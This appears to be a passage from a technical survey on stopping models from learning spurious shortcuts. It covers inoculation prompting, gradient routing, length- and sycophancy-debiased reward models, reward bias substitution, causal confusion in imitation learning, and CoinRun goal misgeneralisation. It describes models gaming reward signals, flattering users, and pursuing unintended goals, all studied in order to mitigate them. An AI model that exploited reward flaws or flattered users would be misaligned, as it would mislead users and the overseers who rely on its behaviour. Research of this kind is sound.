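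Suppose ambiance is worth 2.5 points in the training data and 0.2 to the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same kind of prompt throughout, so it raises the trait to 2.5. If an inoculation prompt makes the untrained model add 2 points for ambiance, and k is 0.9, fine-tuning raises the trait only to 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. A prompt that made it add 3 points would lower the trait to −0.25, so the model would mark reviews down for ambiance. Wichers and colleagues found some cases of this overcorrection when they tested the equation separately, with k usually close to 1.

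The equation also suggests choosing a prompt by trying several on the model before fine-tuning and picking the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour, which takes little compute. In the restaurant experiment, the amount of unwanted behaviour a prompt produced had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after fine-tuning. In three other settings, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. The method failed completely with a base model that did not follow the instructions.

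The main danger is that an instruction asking for the unwanted trait also produces the wanted one. In one test, the training replies were both empathetic and playful, and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the empathy. Asking for playfulness also made the model more empathetic before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning taught it little of either trait. The method worked well when playfulness was the wanted trait and brevity the unwanted one.

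Small changes in wording can also matter. In an experiment on models that agree with users' wrong answers to maths problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Longer training may weaken the protection, and some inoculated models became more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to.

Wichers and colleagues tested only training on fixed examples. In Ward and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment, inoculation prompting reduced hacking less than GRAFT did. The two methods did equally well when only half the puzzles allowed hacks, and inoculation is much simpler to apply.

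### What the designer has to know

| Method | What it needs beforehand | Who or what identifies the unwanted feature |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | A sparse autoencoder for the model | A person who reads the units the classifier uses |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | A direction for each unwanted concept | Whoever chooses the directions |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the unwanted examples | A monitor or a person |
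| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour | The designer |

SHIFT requires the least foresight, because the designer only has to recognise the shortcut after the classifier has learned it. It also needs the most preparation, because somebody has to train the autoencoders. Inoculation prompting takes only an added sentence in the training prompt, but the designer must know about the shortcut before training starts. Routing is useful when people can recognise examples of misbehaviour but cannot say what the examples have in common.

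Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, tried to reduce a model's reliance on spurious features without identifying them. They used singular value decomposition to split the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into simple components, ordered by size, and kept only the largest 5–20%. Across three language models and four datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between groups by 23–68% while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. They attribute this to fine-tuning storing the main task in the large components and the shortcuts in the small ones.

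Although trimming needs no labels, this preliminary result still depends partly on them, because the researchers chose how much to trim by measuring the gap on test data with known groups. Part of the improvement may also come from moving the model back toward its state before fine-tuning. In one test on film reviews, the researchers added a marker that perfectly predicted the label. Trimming reduced the model's reliance on the marker only by undoing the fine-tuning as a whole.

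### Missing and scattered concepts

If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has no unit for a concept, nobody can find the concept by inspecting units, but it may still be present in the error ε(x), the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. If the designer leaves the error in place, the classifier may keep using the concept. Deleting all of it is not a good alternative, because when Marks and colleagues removed the errors from the model's residual stream, performance on a grammar test collapsed.

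The best evidence about missing units comes from *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which compares general autoencoders with ones specialised for rare concepts, again on the biographies. In one comparison, SHIFT with the specialised dictionary raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%, and retraining made the two almost equal. In another, the general dictionary did much worse:

| Dictionary | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy after retraining |
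|---|---|---|---|
| General | 68.2% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised | 52.2% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Retraining could not make up for the poorer dictionary here, because the classifier could still detect gender after the ablation and doing so still helped it fit the training biographies. The specialised units accounted for some of what the general dictionary had left in its error term, which is consistent with the missing units being the cause. A designer with only the training biographies could not have seen this.

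A concept can also be spread over many directions. Suppose gender is +1 or −1, and ten directions each contain it plus independent noise of variance 1. A classifier that averages all ten would identify gender correctly 99.9% of the time. If the designer removed five of them, it would still be right 98.7% of the time, and with only one left, 84%. Removing most of the directions therefore achieves much less than it seems to. SHIFT removed 55 units to succeed on the biographies. A probe that measures only one direction could also make the removal look successful when it wasn't.

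Gradient routing and inoculation prompting don't need a unit or direction that represents the concept, so scattered concepts are less of a problem for them. Both depend on how fine-tuning generalises. For routing, training on the flagged examples has to develop features that also apply to the examples the monitor missed. The designer can test whether the forget adapter has absorbed those missed examples only after training, and somebody has to find some of them first. Inoculation needs an instruction that produces the unwanted behaviour and little else, which the designer can partly check before training by trying the instruction on the model.

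## Reward models that score quality without length or flattery

Gradient routing and inoculation prompting limit what a policy learns from a flawed training signal. When that signal comes from a reward model, a designer can also try to correct the reward model. Length is the best-studied spurious feature in reward models. Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, is harder to measure than length. It means telling users what they want to hear.

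### Learning scores from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt, where a person has chosen one of the two. The Bradley-Terry model converts two scores into the probability that a person will choose the first reply:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the replies, and r is the score. The loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made.

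Suppose a reward model judges quality correctly but also adds 0.01 for every token. One reply is 1 point worse than another but 150 tokens longer, so it gets 1.5 more points for length and scores 0.5 higher overall. The model gives the longer reply a probability of σ(0.5), or 0.62, of being the better one. Without the length bonus, the probability would be σ(−1), or 0.27. If the person chose the shorter reply, the loss is 0.97 with the bonus and 0.31 without it, so training on this pair lowers the bonus. Training on pairs in which the person chose the longer reply tends to raise it, and most datasets have more pairs of this second kind.

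*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which people chose the longer reply 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. On one test set, a reward model with 7 billion weights was right 70% of the time, while always picking the longer reply would have been right 66% of the time.

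### How optimisation magnifies a small bias

Reinforcement learning then looks for replies with high scores. The usual objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point π₀. The ideal solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give either of the two replies above. With β = 0.1, the half-point difference in reward multiplies the odds of the longer one by e⁵, or about 148. The policy now gives this worse reply more than 99% of the time, although the reward model assigned only a 62% probability to its being the better one.

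The policy can also write replies unlike any in the preference data. A thousand tokens of padding would add 10 points to the reward, which may be more than any real difference in quality. This problem would not show up in accuracy on held-out pairs, because those pairs have the same range of lengths as the training data.

In 2023, Jeremy Tien and others trained reward models on simulated tasks in which they knew the true reward. The models predicted held-out preferences almost perfectly, but policies trained on them earned high predicted rewards and low true ones. Optimisation had moved the policies into situations that the preference data did not cover. Three factors made this worse: input features with no causal effect on the reward, errors in the stated preferences, and inputs that left out part of the situation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites similar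 evidence from language models, a comparison in which the reward model with the best score on RewardBench, a standard test, produced the weakest policy.

A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, but it also limits real improvement. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a larger β prevented excessive growth in length but made the policy's replies win less often against the starting model's. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token from the score worked somewhat better for them, but the right penalty depends on how length and score are related in the policy's current replies, and this relation changes during training.

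### A length head that the designer discards

*ODIN* instead separates length from quality while the reward model is learning. The last layer produces two scores from the same internal features, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum. Training also minimises

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

where L is the number of tokens in a reply and ρ is the correlation across a batch of replies. The first term discourages the quality score from following length, and the second encourages the length score to do so. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads perpendicular. After training, the designer discards the length head and uses only r_Q for reinforcement learning. The length head has much the same purpose as GRAFT's forget adapter, since it gives training somewhere removable to store what it learns from length.

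Specifying length takes almost no work because a program can count tokens. In the experiment, a rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their replies with those of the starting model. GPT-4 also tends to favour long replies, so they compared policies at equal average length. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained with ODIN always scored higher than the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary training included a length penalty and more tuning. Eight students who rated replies also preferred those from the ODIN policies.

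Accuracy on the two types of pair gives a less favourable picture:

| Reward model | Person chose the longer reply | Person chose the shorter reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People chose the longer reply in 66% of these pairs. The table implies that the ordinary model scored the longer reply higher in about 78% of them and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN's quality score therefore still favoured the longer reply more often than people did, even though the score had almost no correlation with length.

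One possible reason is that the correlation covers replies to different prompts, while a preference compares replies to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has replies of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 1 and 3, and another has replies of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 0 and 2. The correlation across all four replies is zero, but the longer reply scores higher for each prompt.

### Independence penalties

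A correlation can also miss relationships that do not follow a straight line. If replies of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero even though length determines the score.

Causal reward models, which Wang and others proposed in 2025, use a stricter penalty. As Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe the method, the designer names the spurious features in advance and training penalises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions. For length, a designer could sort replies into bands and compare their scores. If a and a′ are scores from one band and b and b′ are scores from another,

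MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)]

where E is an average and k measures how similar two scores are, for example k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²). The result is zero only if both bands have the same distribution of scores. In the example with three lengths, comparing the 100-token and 200-token replies gives 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.37, or about 1.26, so the penalty detects the dependence that the correlation missed.

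This is a form of the independence condition that Veitch and colleagues analysed, so it does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. It can also make the reward model less accurate. If 60% of long replies are good but only 30% of short ones are, an accurate score must be distributed differently in the two length bands, and the penalty discourages that difference.

Flattery raises the same difficulty. A reply that agrees with the user is correct when the user is correct. If users are right more often than not, replies that agree with them are better on average, and a score that is independent of agreement must sometimes be wrong. The designer could penalize agreement only on prompts where the user is mistaken, if somebody can identify those prompts.

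### Rewritten replies and ties

Srivastava and colleagues' own method, CROME, does not require the designer to name any spurious feature. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a good answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then helps to create two types of training pair:

- In a quality pair, the language model improves or worsens one of these qualities in a reply and tries to change little else. The better version counts as the preferred one.
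- In a tie, two existing replies appear under an unrelated question, and the label is that neither is better.

Suppose two replies explain photosynthesis, one of them 150 tokens longer, and the new question is about train times. Neither reply answers it, so a difference between their scores must come from something other than relevance or correctness. The loss on a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] ≈ log 2 + Δ²/8

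where Δ is the difference between the two scores and the approximation holds when Δ is small. A bonus of 0.01 per token makes Δ equal to 1.5 and the loss 0.95, compared with a minimum of 0.69. A tie is therefore a soft restriction. It penalises the squared change in output, like the penalty U in the earlier sections, but the change covers every way in which the two replies happen to differ.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried pairs that differ only in style. In one version, the language model rewrote the rejected reply to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its original style. However, rewriting style often changes the content too. Every type of tie they tried improved on quality pairs alone. Unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, and the style-preserving rewrites did best on a test with reworded inputs.

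Reward models trained from Gemma 2 9B with the Bradley-Terry loss averaged 79.1% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 83.5% with an earlier data-augmentation method called RRM, and 85.5% with CROME. CROME's largest gain over RRM was on safety questions, where accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1%, but accuracy on the harder chat questions fell from 69.2% to 65.8%.

A second version of the reward model, which compares two replies directly, was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording. But rewording reduced its accuracy by 19.8%, nearly as much as the 21.5% for RRM, so much of its lead came from higher accuracy on the original inputs.

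The researchers also tested the reward models under some optimisation pressure, by generating several replies to each prompt and keeping the one each model scored highest. When the models chose from 32 replies, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. This is better evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs, although GPT-4 may share some of the biases that the method is meant to remove.

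The main drawback is the method's reliance on the language model that writes and checks the pairs. That model's judgments of quality, including its mistakes, become part of the specification. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the smaller Gemma 3 27B, CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points for the version that compares replies directly.

A reward model could also satisfy the ties by ignoring style only when a reply is off topic, while still rewarding length in replies that answer the question. The reworded inputs provide some evidence against this, but they do not isolate length.

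Srivastava and colleagues support the quality pairs with a theorem for a simplified model, in which the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. The theorem assumes that changing a quality leaves the spurious features unchanged. This is often false for length, since adding a missing step to a proof makes the proof longer.

According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Moya and others proved in 2026 that learning from preferences can pick up a spurious feature either because the feature differs on average between chosen and rejected replies or because it correlates with real quality. Moya and others then proved, again in a simplified model, that adding ties between equally good replies reduces this vulnerability without harming what the model learns about quality. The replies in each tied pair differ only in spurious features, and how to construct such pairs automatically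 remains an open problem in their work.

### Removing formatting features with SteerRM

A designer can also edit a reward model after training. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to do this for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points.

They specified the feature with 500 pairs of identically worded replies, one with Markdown and one without. They used these pairs to find the ten autoencoder units that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown, and set those units to zero whenever the reward model scored a reply. Most of the units that responded to formatting were in the first few layers. The method needs no retraining, but needs an autoencoder that fits the reward model.

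They tested the method on RM-Bench, which has correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown. In easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted. In normal comparisons, both answers have the same style, and in hard ones, the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on all three kinds of comparison.

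Across six reward models, accuracy on hard comparisons rose by an average of 7.3 points. The model with the largest gain in the main experiment improved by 10.3 points on hard comparisons but fell by 5.5 on easy ones, and its average accuracy rose by 1.6. The edit targets Markdown, so a preference for long plain text may remain.

The edit may also remove more than formatting, because SteerRM replaces the activations in the edited layers with the autoencoder's reconstruction and so discards whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Reconstruction alone, with no units removed, changed the scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points at the layers the researchers considered suitable. They avoided the later layers, where the reconstruction was much worse.

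### Reweighting the preference data

Wang and colleagues left the reward model's architecture alone and changed how much each training pair counts. Their method, patterning, first trains a reward model in the ordinary way, then samples many slightly different versions of its weights. Suppose the versions that have a lower loss on one training pair also tend to have a lower loss on hard comparisons. Giving that pair more weight should then improve the reward model's performance on hard comparisons. The measure of this effect is called a susceptibility:

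χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

where φ is the loss on a group of RM-Bench comparisons, ℓ is the loss on the training pair, L is the average training loss, and Cov is the covariance across the sampled versions. A negative χ means that more weight on the pair should lower φ.

The designer specifies the desired changes in loss for easy, normal and hard comparisons. The main experiment used (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower one on the others. Patterning calculates the smallest set of changes to the pairs' weights that should move the losses in those proportions, and a second round of training uses the new weights. About 5% of the pairs, nearly 4,000, ended up with negative weights. The researchers swapped the labels on those pairs, so the reward model trained on the opposite of the annotator's choice.

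The table shows average accuracy over five runs with Gemma 2 9B. The finer version sets separate targets for five kinds of question. RewardBench 2 is a separate test, and none of the targets came from it.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
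| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 45 points to 17, but average accuracy hardly changed. Part of the loss on easy comparisons is expected when the bias weakens, since the ordinary reward model got some of those right only because the correct answer looked better. The new reward model relies less on style, but the result doesn't show that it is better at recognising quality.

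The average also hides a serious failure on one type of question. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, for which the correct reply answers and the incorrect one refuses. Accuracy on the easy comparisons of this type fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected reply was a refusal and the chosen reply was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. When the researchers reset the weights to 1, the fall shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on hard comparisons remained. Length in these pairs mostly reflected whether the reply answered the question, so suppressing length also suppressed a signal the designers wanted the model to use.

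Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder method that based the weights on length alone, with a similar overall strength, and it did worse. In a single run, accuracy was 72.0% on hard comparisons and 46.3% on easy ones, so the bias had reversed. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. The weights can be reused for related models. Weights from the 9B model raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used RM-Bench for both the targets and the main test, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither test was fully independent.

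Collecting more data can make it possible to avoid the trade-off between easy and hard comparisons. Wang and colleagues cite a reward model with 8 billion weights that reached 97.0% on easy comparisons, 95.0% on normal ones and 86.5% on hard ones. It was trained on 26 million curated pairs, about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues used themselves.

### Reward bias substitution

All these results concern how a reward model ranks replies or how well the replies it scores highest do overall. Lamparth and colleagues argue that such results are not enough to show that a correction worked. Spurious features are correlated with one another, so a policy that can no longer gain reward from one may move toward another, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

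A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 1 for each standard deviation of expressed confidence. Suppose also that in the starting policy's replies, these two features follow a normal distribution with a correlation of −0.5, because hedging takes extra words. With β = 1, the formula for the ideal policy gives these changes in the average reply, in standard deviations:

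| Reward model | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| With both bonuses | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Without the length bonus | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Removing the length bonus doubles the rise in confidence, even though the confidence bonus is unchanged. The length bonus had encouraged hedging, which partly offset the confidence bonus. Someone inspecting the corrected reward model would find no length bonus and the same confidence bonus as before, so the correction would look successful.

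If the correlation were +0.5, removing the length bonus would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. The outcome therefore depends on the policy's replies as well as on the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues' main theorem builds on this idea. They hold the reward model, the correction and the test data fixed, vary only the starting policy, and get four different outcomes. An evaluator cannot tell these outcomes apart using any score computed from the test data, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test reply.

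They classify the outcomes by what happens to true quality and to the other spurious features when a policy trains on the corrected reward:

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

According to a second theorem, measuring the policies before and after the correction is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions and assumes that the evaluator can measure true quality and has a list of the spurious features. The definitions count any change in another feature, in either direction. So in the example with a correlation of +0.5, the table would class the correction as a contaminated success at best, even though it weakens two biases at once.

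### Evidence for substitution

Lamparth and colleagues tested the argument by training Llama 3.2 3B with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each penalty. The table compares the penalties of 0 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
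| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the damage.

It is less clear that substitution best describes that damage. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. The penalty may have lowered accuracy mainly by making replies too short, which would be closer to overcorrection, with higher confidence as a side effect. The reward model also had 86.5% accuracy on hard RM-Bench comparisons, so it may have had little length bias to correct. The experiment does show that a length penalty can shorten replies as intended while making a policy less accurate and more confident.

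Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published method that recalibrates scores to remove the effect of length. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. These correlations pool replies to different prompts, as ODIN's penalty does. Among replies to the same prompt, four of the five models preferred shorter ones after the correction, and for three of these the new bias was larger than the original. On maths problems, all five still favoured longer replies. Using the corrected scores to choose among several answers lowered one reward model's accuracy on maths problems by 3.6 points.

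A penalty on length could also lead a policy to substitute flattery. In 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that did not. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the Llama experiment, so a correlation between two features does not guarantee that a policy penalised for one will shift to the other.

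Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 publications on correcting reward biases. Twelve reported that true quality improved in a trained policy but did not check what happened to the other spurious features, and five showed quality falling in at least one setting. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of a trained policy. None provided enough evidence to rule out substitution, though this does not mean that the methods failed.

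### What methods without a named feature can answer

The argument is strongest against corrections for a single feature, such as ODIN's. CROME's ties discourage a reward model from relying on many features at once, because two replies to the same question usually differ in length, confidence, formatting and tone. A model that replaced a length bonus with a confidence bonus would still have a high loss on ties between confident and hesitant replies.

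This protection covers only differences between the tied replies. If hardly any of them use false citations, for example, the ties barely penalise a bonus for citations, and a policy could later learn to exploit that bonus. A designer could reduce the problem by making new ties from the policy's own replies during training. Moya and others also ask how to direct ties toward the most harmful features, which remains an open question.

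Patterning doesn't require anyone to name a feature either, but its targets come from a benchmark that varies only length and formatting, so they don't directly limit confidence.

Broader coverage also does not replace measurements on a trained policy. CROME's tests with up to 32 replies per prompt come closer to this, because they measure the quality of the replies that its scores select. To test for substitution, they would also have to track length, confidence and sycophancy in those replies. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this, with at least two different starting policies, and acknowledge that it can only rule out substitution among the features measured.

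Ties based on unrelated questions are particularly weak against flattery. If a user claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a reply that agrees is flattering because of what the user said. Under a question about train times, the same reply no longer agrees with anybody, so the tie cannot train the reward model to ignore agreement. Quality pairs are more useful here if the language model writing them identifies the user's claim as false and makes the accurate reply preferred. Wang and colleagues suggest that patterning could take its targets from pairs of datasets that differ in how sycophantic they are, which would again require somebody to recognise flattery first.

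## Policies that act on the intended cause

Unlike a reward model, which scores text that something else has produced, a policy influences its own inputs through its actions, so a small mistake can take it into situations that its training data never covered. Some of a policy's shortcuts are habits of behaviour, such as always running right, which may not depend on any input feature that a designer could remove.

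### The brake light

The simplest way to train a policy is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes an imaginary car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to learn from the road and drives better.

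A hypothetical example shows why the usual checks miss this. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains five stops of 20 frames each, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is 99% accurate on this recording and on others like it. On the road, the rule never brakes, because the light can't come on until the car has braked. Exposing the cow classifier's shortcut took a cow on a beach, but here the policy itself breaks the correlation as soon as it takes over from the expert.

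De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and they found signs of it in an earlier study by Dequan Wang and others. In that study, two policies with the same architecture learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions as input.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
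| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot, and nobody checked which features the policies used, so the comparison shows worse driving without establishing its cause.

De Haan and colleagues therefore produced the effect on purpose by adding the expert's previous action to what the policy saw in two simple control tasks and three Atari video games, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. The policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations with or without this addition, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or never did. In Pong, they scored fewer points despite having a lower loss on held-out data.

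### Choosing a mask by trial

The remedy of de Haan and colleagues is to learn a policy for every possible set of permitted variables and then find out which set works. Let x be a list of n variables that describe the situation, and let g be a mask of n ones and zeros. A single network computes the action as

f(x ⊙ g, g)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so that a zero in g hides the corresponding variable. The network also receives g itself, which lets it distinguish a hidden variable from one whose value happens to be zero. During training, each example comes with a random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action as well as it can from whatever remains visible.

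The demonstrations cannot show which mask is right, so the second stage gathers new evidence. In one version, the policy plays each episode with a sampled mask. After each episode, a linear regression on the total rewards estimates how much each variable contributes, and the next mask is more likely to include the variables with high estimates. With 30 variables there are about a billion masks, but the regression has only 30 weights and a constant to estimate. In the other version, an expert labels the situations in which differently masked policies disagree most, and each mask's score depends on how well its policy matches those labels.

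On the two control tasks, playing episodes identified the correct mask, and after tens of episodes the reward was close to that of a policy trained without the previous action as an input. A rival method that learns by comparing its own behaviour with the expert's needed about 1,500 episodes on one of these tasks. Expert labels also identified the right variables on the control tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard method for asking an expert about situations the policy encounters. The labels did not help on the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the game score.

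The method doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature, but it assumes that the feature has its own variable. Images aren't divided into such variables, so de Haan and colleagues first compressed each Atari frame to 30 or 50 numbers with a network that tends to put different properties in different numbers. The compression reduced performance somewhat. With it, the chosen masks matched the unconfounded policy's performance in two games and improved performance in the third. When the researchers used a rotation to mix the three variables of one control task, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

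The trial episodes are a more practical obstacle. For a real car, they would include drives with masks that hide the pedestrians.

### Copycat policies

A designer who knows what the nuisance is can skip the trials. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) assumes the nuisance is the expert's previous action. This is a reasonable guess when a policy sees several recent observations and the expert's actions change slowly. For example, an expert driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action fails to match the expert only once, at that change, but a car that follows this policy never drives off.

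The experiments used six simulated robots. The policies received joint positions but not velocities, so they needed at least two observations to infer how fast a limb was moving, and the same two observations revealed the previous action. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's next action was easier to predict from its last nine actions than the expert's was. A walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action, and some cloned policies for a running robot never made it move.

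Adversarial training can remove the previous action from a policy's internal features, but it removes too much else with it. A second network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from those features, while the features are trained to defeat it. Suppose there are two equally common actions and the expert repeats the last one 95% of the time. A prediction that is statistically independent of the previous action can then be right at most 55% of the time, however well the policy perceives its surroundings.

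Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the correct next action as well. It gains nothing from features that merely reveal the next action, since it already has that, so the policy can keep them. What the policy loses is any further information about the previous action. In the terms of Veitch and colleagues, the features should be independent of the nuisance among examples with the same label. The full objective is

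min over E, F, max over D of: L(F(e), aₜ) + λ·KL − α·L(D(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

Here E is the encoder that produces the features e, F predicts the next action aₜ from them, D is the adversary, and L is the prediction error. The KL term penalises the encoder for passing on more information than it needs. (In practice, F sees a noisy version of e and D sees its average.)

The table gives the average reward over five policies for four of the robots.

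| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with adversary | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

The method of de Haan and colleagues did worse than this on the robots where it could run, even with 100 interactions with the environment. Wen and colleagues attributed this to its need for separate variables. On the Hopper, their own method without the information penalty had about ten times the ordinary policy's held-out error in predicting the expert's next action, but it earned more than twice the reward. Choosing between these two policies by held-out error would therefore have selected the one that earned less reward.

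The gains were not significant on tasks with image inputs. The method also removes no other nuisance information, except what the information penalty happens to remove.

### Dropping whole objects

For images, *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) makes the weaker assumption that the nuisance is a visible object that looks different from the rest of the scene. In the paper's Pong experiments, an ordinary cloned policy relied on the score display. It played badly whether the display was visible or covered, while a policy trained with the display covered played well in both conditions.

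The OREO method first trains a network to describe each small region of an image with one of 512 codes. Regions that look alike tend to get the same code, so the paddles in Pong share one code, or a few similar ones, and the score digits have others. While the policy trains, OREO randomly switches off each code half of the time, which hides every region with that code at once. Because the score is missing from half of the examples, the policy cannot rely on it alone.

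Ordinary dropout, which hides individual units at random, is weaker because the remaining units usually still show the object. Independent noise on many copies of a forbidden input fails for the same reason.

Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, OREO raised the mean score from 73.2% for plain cloning to 105.6%. The best alternative, which hides random square blocks, reached 91.7%. The median rose much less, from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain in the mean. OREO did worse than plain cloning in some games, such as Asterix, where the score fell from 292 to 181.

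It also helped in a driving simulator, where policies learned from 150 demonstrations with no added nuisance. The success rate rose from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on longer routes with moving obstacles.

As a feature prior, OREO discourages reliance on any single object, and it treats the score and the ball alike. This suits scenes where several objects carry the information the policy needs. If only one object matters, the policy has to act without it half the time during training.

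### Running past the coin

In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the policy's own actions, so training would soon stop a policy from waiting for the brake light. But the policy can still learn the wrong goal if that goal and the intended one earn the same reward throughout training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the policy stays competent in new situations but pursues the unintended goal.

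The standard example of an agent that learned the wrong goal is the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin when it has been moved. Lauro Langosco and others reported in 2022 that such agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies on their way past the coin. They counted these runs separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck, because dying or getting stuck doesn't indicate a wrong goal. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. As that share rose, the agents ran past the coin less often.

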